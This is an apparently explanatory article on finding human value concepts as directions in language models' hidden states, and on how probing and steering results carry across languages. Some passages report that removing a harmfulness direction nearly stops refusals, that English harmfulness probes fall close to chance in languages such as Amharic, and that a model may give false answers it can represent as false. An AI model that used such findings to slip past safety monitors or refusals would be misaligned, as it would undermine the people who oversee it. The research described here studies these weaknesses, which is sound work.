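# Human value concepts in the internal representations of language models, in English and in other languages

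## What does it mean to say that a model encodes a value concept?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Its intermediate calculations produce long lists of numbers. In representation engineering, researchers search these lists for patterns that match ideas a person would recognise, such as honesty or the difference between French and English, and use the patterns to monitor a model or change what it writes.

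Value concepts are ideas about human values. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the term and examines seven of them: commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duty), utilitarianism (the ethics of consequences for well-being), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. It covers sixteen languages, whereas earlier work had mostly used English. Researchers can test whether a pattern found in English text reappears in Swahili or Korean, and the results so far partly conflict. But "the model encodes fairness" can mean several things, and the tests do not all address the same meaning.

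### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It splits text into much smaller pieces in some languages than in others. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, translated one set of English prompts and found that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed about 1.1 tokens in Mandarin and 8.2 in Telugu for each word of the English original.

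Each token then gets a starting list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the list that came in. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, so the hidden states for one token contain about 100,000 numbers in total.

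Researchers looking for a concept must choose which tokens and layers to read. Many studies read only the last token's hidden state, which can reflect the whole text because attention carries information forward. Others average over all tokens, as Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers. The choice of layer also matters. Xu and colleagues read the last token at every layer and, unless they state otherwise, report results from the layer that worked best.

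### Concepts as directions

A list of 3,584 numbers is a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, abstract concepts correspond to directions in such a space. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", so one direction seems to represent the change from male to female.

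*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "linear". It may mean that changing the concept always moves the hidden state along the same line, that a linear formula can measure the concept from a hidden state, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. The paper proves that the three are connected, but the proof applies to the last layer, just before the model computes word probabilities. Experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, where most of the evidence on values comes from, and the theory does not really cover those layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch as an open problem.

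The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is too loose for any counterexample to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim limited to one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of test data.

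Whether researchers find a concept in a model can depend on how they define it. In one case, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its hidden states. A linear formula for "black stone or white stone" was right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while one for "my stone or your stone" was right 99 per cent of the time. The hidden states contained the information, but the first test used a different distinction. The same could happen with values. In the study by Xu and colleagues, "fairness" means whatever separates the two sides of StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypes, and a different fairness dataset might give a different direction or none.

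### Contrast pairs and the concept vector

To find a direction, researchers usually start from contrast pairs: two texts that differ, ideally, only in whether they express the concept. Xu and colleagues give as an example for harmfulness a request for a tutorial on making a breakfast and a request for a tutorial on making a bomb. They run both texts through the model, take the hidden states at the last token, subtract one from the other, and average over all N pairs:

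v = (1/N) × Σ (r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ is the hidden state of the positive text in a pair, r⁻ is the hidden state of the negative text, and v is the concept vector. The method is called difference in means because subtracting the mean of all the negative hidden states from the mean of all the positive ones gives the same vector.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two positive texts have hidden states (3, 1) and (2, 2), and their negative partners have (1, 1) and (0, 2). The difference within each pair is (2, 0), so the concept vector is (2, 0). Subtracting the negative average, (0.5, 1.5), from the positive average, (2.5, 1.5), gives the same vector. The second number differs between pairs but is the same within each pair, so it cancels out.

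Matching (3, 1) with (0, 2) and (2, 2) with (1, 1) also gives (2, 0), so pairing doesn't change the result of the arithmetic. It helps with choosing the texts, because well-made pairs keep other differences out of the comparison, as Wehner and colleagues note. If the second number tracks text length and the positive texts are all longer, at (3, 3) and (2, 4), the vector becomes (2, 2), and half of it reflects length. Real pairs are rarely perfect. The breakfast and bomb texts differ in harmfulness, but also in topic, since one is about food and the other is about weapons.

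To test a vector, researchers multiply it number by number with the hidden state of each new text and add up the products to get a score. In an unseen pair, a short positive text might be at (2, 0) and a long negative one at (0, 3). The clean vector (2, 0) scores them 4 and 0, which correctly ranks the positive text higher. The contaminated vector (2, 2) scores them 4 and 6, which is the wrong order. Recognition accuracy, the measure Xu and colleagues use, is the share of unseen pairs that a vector puts in the right order, with 50 per cent as chance. This test is fairly lenient compared with the task of a safety monitor, which has to classify each text on its own using a fixed threshold.

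### Reading a concept, steering with it, and holding a value

All of this is probing, which tests whether a concept can be read from a model's hidden states without changing them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates these two claims. A probe can also pick up other features that correlate with the concept. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly be detecting whether the text is about men.

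Steering tests whether the model uses the encoded concept. While the model runs, the experimenter adds the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden states and checks whether the output changes. In the two-number example, adding (2, 0) to the negative text at (0, 2) moves it to (2, 2), the position of its positive partner. The later layers then process a hidden state like that of a positive text. If the model's answers shift accordingly, the direction has some influence on behaviour. The useful range of strengths is limited because too much makes the text incoherent.

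A vector that detects a concept well can often steer a model towards it, but Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found some that steer the model away from it. They studied single attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) in three models and on five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector scored the wealth-seeking answer above the other about 97 per cent of the time, yet adding the vector made the model less wealth-seeking, and adding more of it strengthened the effect. They had searched for the three most extreme cases for each model and concept, so we can't judge from those cases alone how common the problem is. But flipping the sign of suspect vectors in a standard steering method improved the method in 27 of 30 experiments, which suggests that the problem is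 not limited to the extreme cases.

There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish probes from steering vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that they are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If the first coordinate is measured in new units that double all its values, a steering vector of (2, 2) becomes (4, 2), but a probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before. The two pointed in the same direction under the old units and no longer do. Much of this research uses one list for both jobs, which assumes a particular choice of units.

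Holding a value takes more than understanding it. When people say that someone holds a value, they usually mean that the person tends to act on it, in many situations and under some pressure. A swindler, for example, needs to understand honesty well but does not hold it as a value. Two recent studies show how far a model's conduct can depart from the values it recognizes.

*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe trained to detect harmful requests outputs 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe responses outputs 0.069. Both are right, because the request is harmful and the model refuses it. A developer who took the first number as a warning about the model's behaviour would have misread it.

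*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) gives worrying evidence that a model can register that a request is harmful and still answer it. The paper computes a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages, meaning languages with a lot of text online. In those languages, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests, and removing it from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced refusals of harmful requests almost to zero. The same direction still separated the two kinds of request well above chance in low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Khmer. Yet across three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests was only 43.9 per cent in the low-resource languages, compared with 87.9 per cent in the high-resource ones.

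### Three meanings of "English-centred"

Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier research had found abstract concepts as directions in language models, "predominantly centered around English". The phrase refers to what researchers had studied, since the introduction uses similar words about existing studies, which "have primarily focused on English". Out of context, it could be misread as a claim that the models' concepts cluster around English.

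Research on language model safety focuses mostly on English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that English dominated benchmarks, alignment methods and attack studies, even though the review excluded studies that looked only at English.

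A model can also be English-centred in its training data. English makes up about 90 per cent of the data for Llama 2 but about 30 per cent for BLOOMZ, which was built to be multilingual. Chichewa makes up 0.00007 per cent of BLOOMZ's data. These proportions are not enough to establish how a model arranges concepts internally.

The remaining sense concerns how a model's representations of a concept in different languages relate to one another. A model may represent fairness in a form closest to the English one, whatever language it reads. Testing this requires evidence from hidden states. One approach is to compute a concept vector in each language and compare the angles between the vectors, although Park and colleagues show that a model's outputs do not determine one correct way to measure angles. Another, the logit lens, decodes middle layers into words to see which language appears.

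Heavy training on English does not guarantee the result. Xu and colleagues found that, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the vectors for the other languages resembled one another more than they resembled the English vectors. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which breaks hidden states down into many small features, likewise reports the lowest cross-lingual similarity for English. A model might still pass through English in some other way, but both findings are reason not to infer the third sense from the second.

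This distinction matters for safety tools because developers build most of them in English, while people use the models in many languages. If the only issue is that researchers have mostly studied English, an English probe may work well in other languages, but someone has to test it. If the problem is too little training data, models may represent the concept less clearly in some languages, and adjusting the probe's threshold will help only partly. If models represented harmfulness in a near-English form whatever the input language, one English probe might work for all languages.

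Balani and Panda trained a probe for harmfulness on English hidden states only, then applied it to machine translations in nine other languages. They measured the chance that the probe scores a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the probe scored at least 0.977 in every language on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a harder test set, in which harmless requests sound like harmful ones (such as asking how to kill a frozen program), the score was still 0.993 in French. It dropped to about 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu, and to 0.561 in Amharic, which is little better than guessing.

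Poor translation probably explains some of the Amharic result, but not the Telugu one. The Telugu translations were about as good as the Vietnamese ones by an automatic check, and Vietnamese scored 0.981. The result also casts some doubt on the reassuring half of Aziz and colleagues' findings, because their harmless prompts were easy ones. A developer who tested the English probe only against ordinary instructions would have found no problem in any of the nine languages.

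## What have studies in English found about values inside models?

### The first experiments

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the field its name. Other researchers had already located truthfulness in hidden states or steered models with difference vectors. This paper combined the two approaches and tried them on many concepts, including honesty, utility, morality, power and bias. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 chat models, and the texts were in English.

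To find a direction for utility, they took pairs of short scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, with one scenario in each pair more pleasant than the other. They put each scenario into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of utility in it and stops just before the answer. They then took the differences between paired hidden states, as in the difference-in-means method, but applied principal component analysis instead of averaging them. This analysis finds the line along which a set of points varies most. Between 5 and 128 texts were usually enough. The method needs labels only to choose the layer and decide which end of the line means "more". Without the template, accuracy fell sharply, so the vectors seem to depend on a prompt that asks for a judgement.

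The resulting vectors were 81.0 per cent accurate for utility, 85.0 for morality and 72.5 for power. For honesty, the researchers told the model to be honest or dishonest and compared its hidden states as it wrote. The resulting vector correctly identified which instruction the model had received more than 90 per cent of the time, though this is an easy test because the prompt contains the instruction. A monitor for immorality built the same way also reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless answers.

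Besides measuring reading accuracy and steering the model, Zou and colleagues proposed removing a direction to see whether performance drops, then restoring it to see whether performance recovers. They compared five ways of computing the utility direction. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, read utility best, but adding its direction to the hidden states had almost no effect. The difference in means did best overall. The behaviour test was crude because a sentiment classifier scored the model's continuations, so "higher utility" in practice meant more cheerful text.

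The best-known result from Zou and colleagues concerns TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the highest probability to the true answer only 29.9 per cent of the time, while a truthfulness vector read from its hidden states picked the true answer 69.8 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the model knowingly gives false answers. The result doesn't prove this, since a misconception can be the most probable next text simply because people repeat it often, without the model intending to deceive.

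Steering the models worked to varying degrees. Adding a fixed honesty vector to the 13-billion-parameter model raised its TruthfulQA score from 35.9 to 42.4 per cent. Using a new vector for each question, computed from one prompt that asks for a truthful answer and one that asks for an untruthful answer, raised the score to 54.0 per cent. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights to imitate steering. This lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, or raised it to 110.0 when they reversed the sign. The effect on the 13-billion-parameter model was smaller.

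For bias they used StereoSet, as Xu and colleagues later did for fairness. They computed the vector only from racial stereotypes, but subtracting it also reduced stereotypes about gender and occupation. When they asked the 13-billion-parameter model to describe a patient with the disease sarcoidosis, it described a black woman 60 per cent of the time without steering and 13 per cent with it. This is decent evidence that a vector can generalise beyond the examples used to compute it, at least within English.

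### Separate directions for moral foundations

Most of these experiments studied one concept at a time. Recent studies have used theories from psychology to investigate the harder question of whether a model distinguishes several values from one another.

Moral Foundations Theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. It classes care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Some psychologists reject the theory and argue that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. If they are right about the language people write, a model trained on it might have one moral direction rather than five or six.

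In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested five moral foundations in seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used a language model to expand a published set of English vignettes to about 200 scenarios per foundation. They computed difference-in-means vectors, using the other foundations or breaches of mere social convention as the contrast. They then tested the vectors on English Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

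All five vectors separated the labelled posts from the comparison texts in all seven base models. So the models learn these distinctions during ordinary pretraining on text, before developers try to teach them good behaviour. But the separation was often weak, with gaps between the two sets of scores ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, even the largest gap means that a labelled post outscores a comparison text only about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers also report each result at the layer where the gap was largest, which slightly inflates the figures. Authority was typically the most clearly separated foundation and loyalty the least.

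Further training changed the directions differently in different model families. It widened the gap for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B but narrowed the gap for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Further training also made the Llama directions more consistent across layers. Moral posts scored on the wrong side of the social-convention baseline in 33 per cent of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 4 per cent in the instruction-tuned version.

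To check whether the vectors affect output, Yu and colleagues added them while the models filled in a standard moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for the target foundation rose almost linearly as the researchers added more of the vector, and fell when they subtracted it. Instruction tuning again had opposite effects in different model families, cutting the response to steering by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models and more than tripling it in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering a model towards the binding foundations also made its stated ideology more conservative, as the link between the two in people would predict. These results are causal evidence only about questionnaire answers, which may not match how a model acts on a real request.

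They also used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to break the hidden states down into many small features. In Llama, care split into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's vector worked better than steering with the vector itself in 17 of 20 cases.

Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions. But a defender of the harm theory could easily reply that the directions may differ only in subject matter, with the same moral component in each. Stories about disloyalty tend to involve teams, families and countries, while stories about sanctity tend to involve bodies and disgust. The comparison with social conventions removes only what all the stories share, so these differences in subject matter remain.

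### How the moral directions fit together

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined the angles between the directions for different foundations. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The similarities would all be near 1 if a model had only a general detector for moral content, and near 0 if it stored each foundation separately, with nothing in common.

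The study used three small base models from the OLMo family and six foundations, including liberty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 English sentence pairs for each foundation, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear classifier on 32 pairs per foundation and used its weights as the foundation's direction. The classifiers were almost perfect on the remaining eight pairs per foundation, but with so few test pairs, these results show little more than that the foundations are easy to detect.

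In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average similarity between the six moral directions was about 0.26. To check whether any six concepts would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral classifiers in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but share something that this mixed set of concepts does not. They may share emotional content rather than morality, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether six kinds of emotional but non-moral text would overlap as much.

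A further check shows that the design of the data can easily create a shared direction. When the six non-moral concepts were all contrasted with the same 40 neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concepts. Pairing each sentence with its own matched neutral sentence prevents this.

The study also recomputed the directions from the original English vignettes, using five per foundation, and compared them with the directions from the generated sentences. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the similarity between the two directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 for authority and was highest for liberty, at 0.21. Random directions in such a large space would have a similarity very close to 0, so the agreement is probably real, but some of it may come from the part that all moral directions share. Five vignettes also give a noisy estimate.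 Comparisons between a concept's direction in English and its direction in Korean need to account for how low the similarity can be between two estimates of the same value in the same model, even when both use English.

The results also depended on the method. Principal component analysis on paired differences, the approach of Zou and colleagues, gave poor directions on these 32 pairs. The first component explained only 8 to 11 per cent of the variance and separated moral from neutral text badly. The directions from classifier weights and differences in means agreed with each other far better, with similarities of about 0.7.

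Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence that the six directions fell into the individualizing and binding groups, but the test could not have given a significant result at the usual cut-off of 0.05. It measures how far similarities within the theory's two groups exceed those between them, and compares the result with other ways of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. Only 10 such splits exist, so even if the theory's split ranked first, the p-value would be 0.10. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the theory's split never ranked above fourth. The most frequent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups in the theory.

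The training history supports the claim that this structure comes from pretraining. In an untrained model, the average similarity between the foundations was 0.06 and the classifiers performed at chance. By step 5,000, similarity had risen to 0.34 and classifier accuracy was 97 per cent. Similarity then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000.

Reblitz-Richardson then turned to moral dilemmas, with 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. A classifier for each type of dilemma gave a direction d of length 1, and the study measured how much of d lies in the plane spanned by the two foundation directions a and b:

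S = ‖projection of d onto the plane of a and b‖²

S is 1 if the dilemma direction is purely a mixture of the two foundations and 0 if it is unrelated to them. For example, if a and b were at right angles and d had a similarity of 0.25 with each, S would be 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The measured average was close to this, at 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes of foundations that were not involved in the dilemma. The two foundations contributed about equally.

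The direction for a care–authority dilemma contains some care and some authority, but about 88 per cent of it lies elsewhere. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a representation of moral tension itself. Much of it probably comes from a difference in format, because the dilemmas are short stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements. When the study kept only the part of each direction that lies in the space of the six foundations, the dilemmas no longer formed a separate cluster and instead grouped with related foundations.

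The same difference in style caused problems for the classifiers. The foundation directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90 per cent of dilemma pairs. But the cut-off learned from plain statements did not carry over as well, and the authority and loyalty classifiers that used it did little better than chance at labelling single texts.

### Schwartz's circle of values

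Moral Foundations Theory predicts only roughly which values belong together. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values is much more detailed, arranging ten values on a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who prize achievement tend to prize power as well. Values on opposite sides conflict, as self-direction does with conformity. Even in the questionnaires from many countries that support the theory, the circle appears only approximately.

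Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, used the ten values as targets for steering. They had GPT-4o write the English training texts, but simple requests produced skewed data. Texts that expressed "security" were full of words such as "digital" and "financial", while texts without it were not, so the steering vector would partly have represented online safety. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text to express the opposite value in the same setting. This raised the overlap between the two sides' 25 most frequent words from 3 to 17. They found that a hundred such pairs per value were enough for training.

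One method trains a linear classifier on a model's hidden states and uses the classifier's direction as the value vector. To steer the model, it moves each hidden state only as far as needed for the classifier to assign a high probability that the value is present. For example, if the classifier's raw score is −1, the required score is 2 and each unit of movement raises the score by 3, the method moves the hidden state by 1 unit. A separate model turns steering on only for prompts that involve values.

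Three human raters judged that 79 to 87 per cent of Llama-2-7b-chat's steered answers put the target value first. The share was 30 to 43 per cent when the prompt asked the model to play a person with that value, and 47 to 52 per cent with ordinary steering using a difference-in-means vector. The method also worked when the prompt told the model to violate the value. The gate prevented most of the drop in scores that steering otherwise caused on four subjects of the knowledge test MMLU. The average score was 0.476 without steering, 0.455 with the gated method and 0.272 with steering but no gate.

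Jin and colleagues also compared the ten vectors with one another. Values from the same part of Schwartz's circle tended to have similar vectors, but so did some that should conflict, such as security and self-direction. They concluded that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with that of humans.

### Comparing the whole circle

In September 2026, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues published a more systematic test, *Steering Geometry*, which used a finer version of the theory with 20 values. Their dataset has 26,428 English samples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Nearly all the samples come from a collection of real arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. Language models wrote the neutral answers for these samples. Of 100 generated examples checked by hand, 89 were valid.

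Twenty values on a circle are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a similarity for every pair:

T = cos(steps between the two values × 18°)

The expected similarity is cos 18°, or 0.95, for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart, and −1 for opposites, which are ten steps apart. The measured similarities can't be compared directly with these numbers, because all 20 vectors may share a large component, such as "this answer appeals to a value". The researchers therefore subtract the average of the 20 vectors from each one, a step called mean-centring. For example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a similarity of 0.92, so they look almost identical. If the average of all the vectors is (5, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites.

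After centring, a negative similarity only means that two values are further apart than average. Jin and colleagues did not centre their vectors, so a large shared component might also explain why they found security and self-direction so close together.

Abootorabi and colleagues ranked the 190 possible pairs of the twenty values by predicted similarity and by measured similarity, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They did this for seven steering methods. Four derive the vector by comparing the model's activations on the two kinds of answer, as difference in means (which they call CAA) does. The other three search for the vector that best makes the model choose the desired answer.

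| Method | Vector comes from | Match with theory, Qwen3.5-9B base | Match, Qwen3.5-9B instruct | Steering gain, Qwen base (points) | Match, Llama-3.1-8B base | Steering gain, Llama base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
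| ODESteer | activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | behaviour | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | behaviour | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | behaviour | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

The steering gain is the increase in how often the model picks the value-aligned answer out of two. On Qwen, OPT steers about as well as SAS, but its vectors are almost unrelated to the circle. A method like OPT can produce any direction that flips the answer, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value. On Llama, the trade-off between steering well and matching the circle largely disappears, because three of the four activation-based methods also steer far better.

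The score of 0.51 is clearly better than the 0.22 that the researchers got from the model's unprocessed hidden states, and it held up fairly well when they drew fresh samples (0.45) or paraphrased every text (0.44). But it is still far from an exact match to the circle. The reported p-values, as low as one in ten trillion, are too small because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, when all of them come from the same 20 vectors.

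Some of the match may also come from the labels. If an argument expresses both benevolence and universalism and counts towards both, that overlap alone will make their vectors similar. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the figure for SAS on Qwen fell to 0.31. The baseline from unprocessed hidden states also fell, to 0.12, so the change in the mix of samples probably explains part of the drop, but the gap between the two families of methods remained.

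The match improved with model size. With CAA, it rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning weakened the match for every method, as the table shows, but that comparison covers a single Qwen model. Yu and colleagues also found that further training made the moral foundations less distinct in the Qwen family, but made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B. It is too early to conclude that instruction tuning damages value structure in general.

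The geometry also predicted the side effects of steering. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards one value with an activation-based method, the model tended to choose neighbouring values more often and opposing values less often than was typical for each value. With the behaviour-based methods, this pattern was weak on Qwen and reversed on Llama. Predictable side effects may matter more to a developer than the correlation itself, since a vector that raises one value and shifts the others unpredictably is hard to use safely.

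They repeated the comparison with a revised list of six moral foundations, again using English Reddit posts. With the activation-based methods, vectors for foundations in the same group (individualizing or binding) were more similar than vectors for foundations in different groups, by about 0.04 to 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson could not find this split. But the difference is small, and they report no significance test. The revised list also divides fairness into equality and proportionality and puts proportionality in the binding group. For these reasons, the two results don't directly contradict each other. None of these studies tests whether either theory describes a model's vectors when the texts are in another language.

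## Do multilingual models represent concepts in English?

When a model trained mostly on English reads French and answers in Chinese, it might translate the French into English, work in English and translate the result into Chinese, or it might use representations that belong to no particular language. The evidence mostly favours shared representations that are closer to English than to other languages, at least in models trained mainly on English. How much closer they appear depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Most of the tests use everyday words such as "flower" or "book", and none covers a concept like fairness or deontology, so they provide only indirect evidence about values.

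### The logit lens, layer by layer

A model normally turns only its last layer's hidden state into a prediction. It stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and together these lists form the unembedding matrix. The model scores each token by multiplying the numbers in its list by the matching numbers in the hidden state and adding up the results, which is also how a concept vector is used to score a hidden state. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

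Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this last step to an earlier layer and see which words score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020 as the logit lens ("logit" is the technical word for a score).

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate layers into words, to the Llama 2 models. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" with the translation missing. At the last layer, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly ranks 花, the Chinese word for flower, first. But in the middle layers the top word is "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

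The experiment used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in the vocabulary and have a single-token English translation, and tracked the probability of both versions through the layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the logit lens gave an almost random distribution over the vocabulary up to layer 40. The English word was the most likely from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word was the most likely in the last ten layers. The same sequence appeared in the smaller models and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

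The model may translate "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Alternatively, the middle layers may represent the concept of a flower, and the stored list for the English word may just happen to match that representation best.

A made-up example with three numbers shows how the second reading could work. Suppose the list for "flower" is (2, 0, 0) and the list for 花 is (1, 2, 0). A middle layer's hidden state is (2, 0, 5), where the first number stands for the concept. The scores are 4 for "flower" and 2 for 花, which makes the English word about seven times as likely. A later layer then adds 3 to the second number because the answer has to be in Chinese. The hidden state becomes (2, 3, 5) and the scores become 4 and 8, making 花 the more likely word. The lens would show English followed by Chinese, even though the model never translated from English. The third number affects neither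 score, so the lens does not reveal it.

Real hidden states contain a lot of information of this third kind. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the hidden states align with the token lists, compared with how closely the token lists align with one another. This relative alignment stayed at about 20 per cent until layer 70, then rose to 30 per cent as Chinese overtook English. So even where the lens gives "flower" a high probability, most of the hidden state has little to do with choosing the next word. They therefore favour the second reading, in which the model works in a "concept space" that is biased towards English. Their measurement doesn't rule out the first reading, since a hidden state could contain the English word and plenty of other information.

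### Content words and English steering vectors

Translating single words is an artificial task. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) studies longer text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin and reaches the stronger conclusion that models make their main choices of meaning in a representation space close to English.

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat gliding over the water. The logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb.

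The researchers had each model write 720 sentences and checked, for each word, whether its English equivalent appeared when they decoded the layers. For Mandarin, the share of words for which it did was 71 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B. Across all four languages, the share averaged 68 per cent in Mixtral and 55 per cent in Llama. Most of these words were nouns and verbs. Some are spelled the same in English, like the Dutch "water", and decoding can't show which language those belong to.

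Aya trained on 23 languages and Gemma 2 mainly on English, so the two extremes fit the idea that more multilingual training reduces reliance on English. But that idea doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, since both trained on plenty of French and German. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely on English more, which seems doubtful because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest share of all.

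Their steering experiment doesn't depend on the logit lens. For each of 72 target words, they computed a separate topic vector in each language by comparing ten sentences that contained the word with a set of contrasting sentences. While the model completed an open-ended prompt, they added this vector to its hidden states, along with a second vector that pushed the output towards the desired language. They counted steering as successful if the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent. Topic vectors from English generally worked better than those from other languages, including the language the model was writing in.

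Schut and colleagues argue that if models used the same neutral concepts for every language, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. But English vectors could also work better because they are less noisy estimates of a shared direction. The models were trained on far more English text, and they split English words into fewer tokens. In Llama 3.1, the target words averaged 1.4 tokens in English and about 2.1 in German and Dutch. Vectors for the same topic were also fairly similar across languages, although each had a language-specific component. The experiment shows that English vectors steer these topics better, but it doesn't establish the reason.

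In their tests on factual knowledge, they blended the hidden states for "The capital of Canada is" in English with those for the same phrase in Dutch, in different proportions. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed with the blend. The models answered in English more often than in the other language. These results seem to fit knowledge shared across languages, with English as the default output, better than knowledge stored in English.

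### Moving a concept from one translation to another

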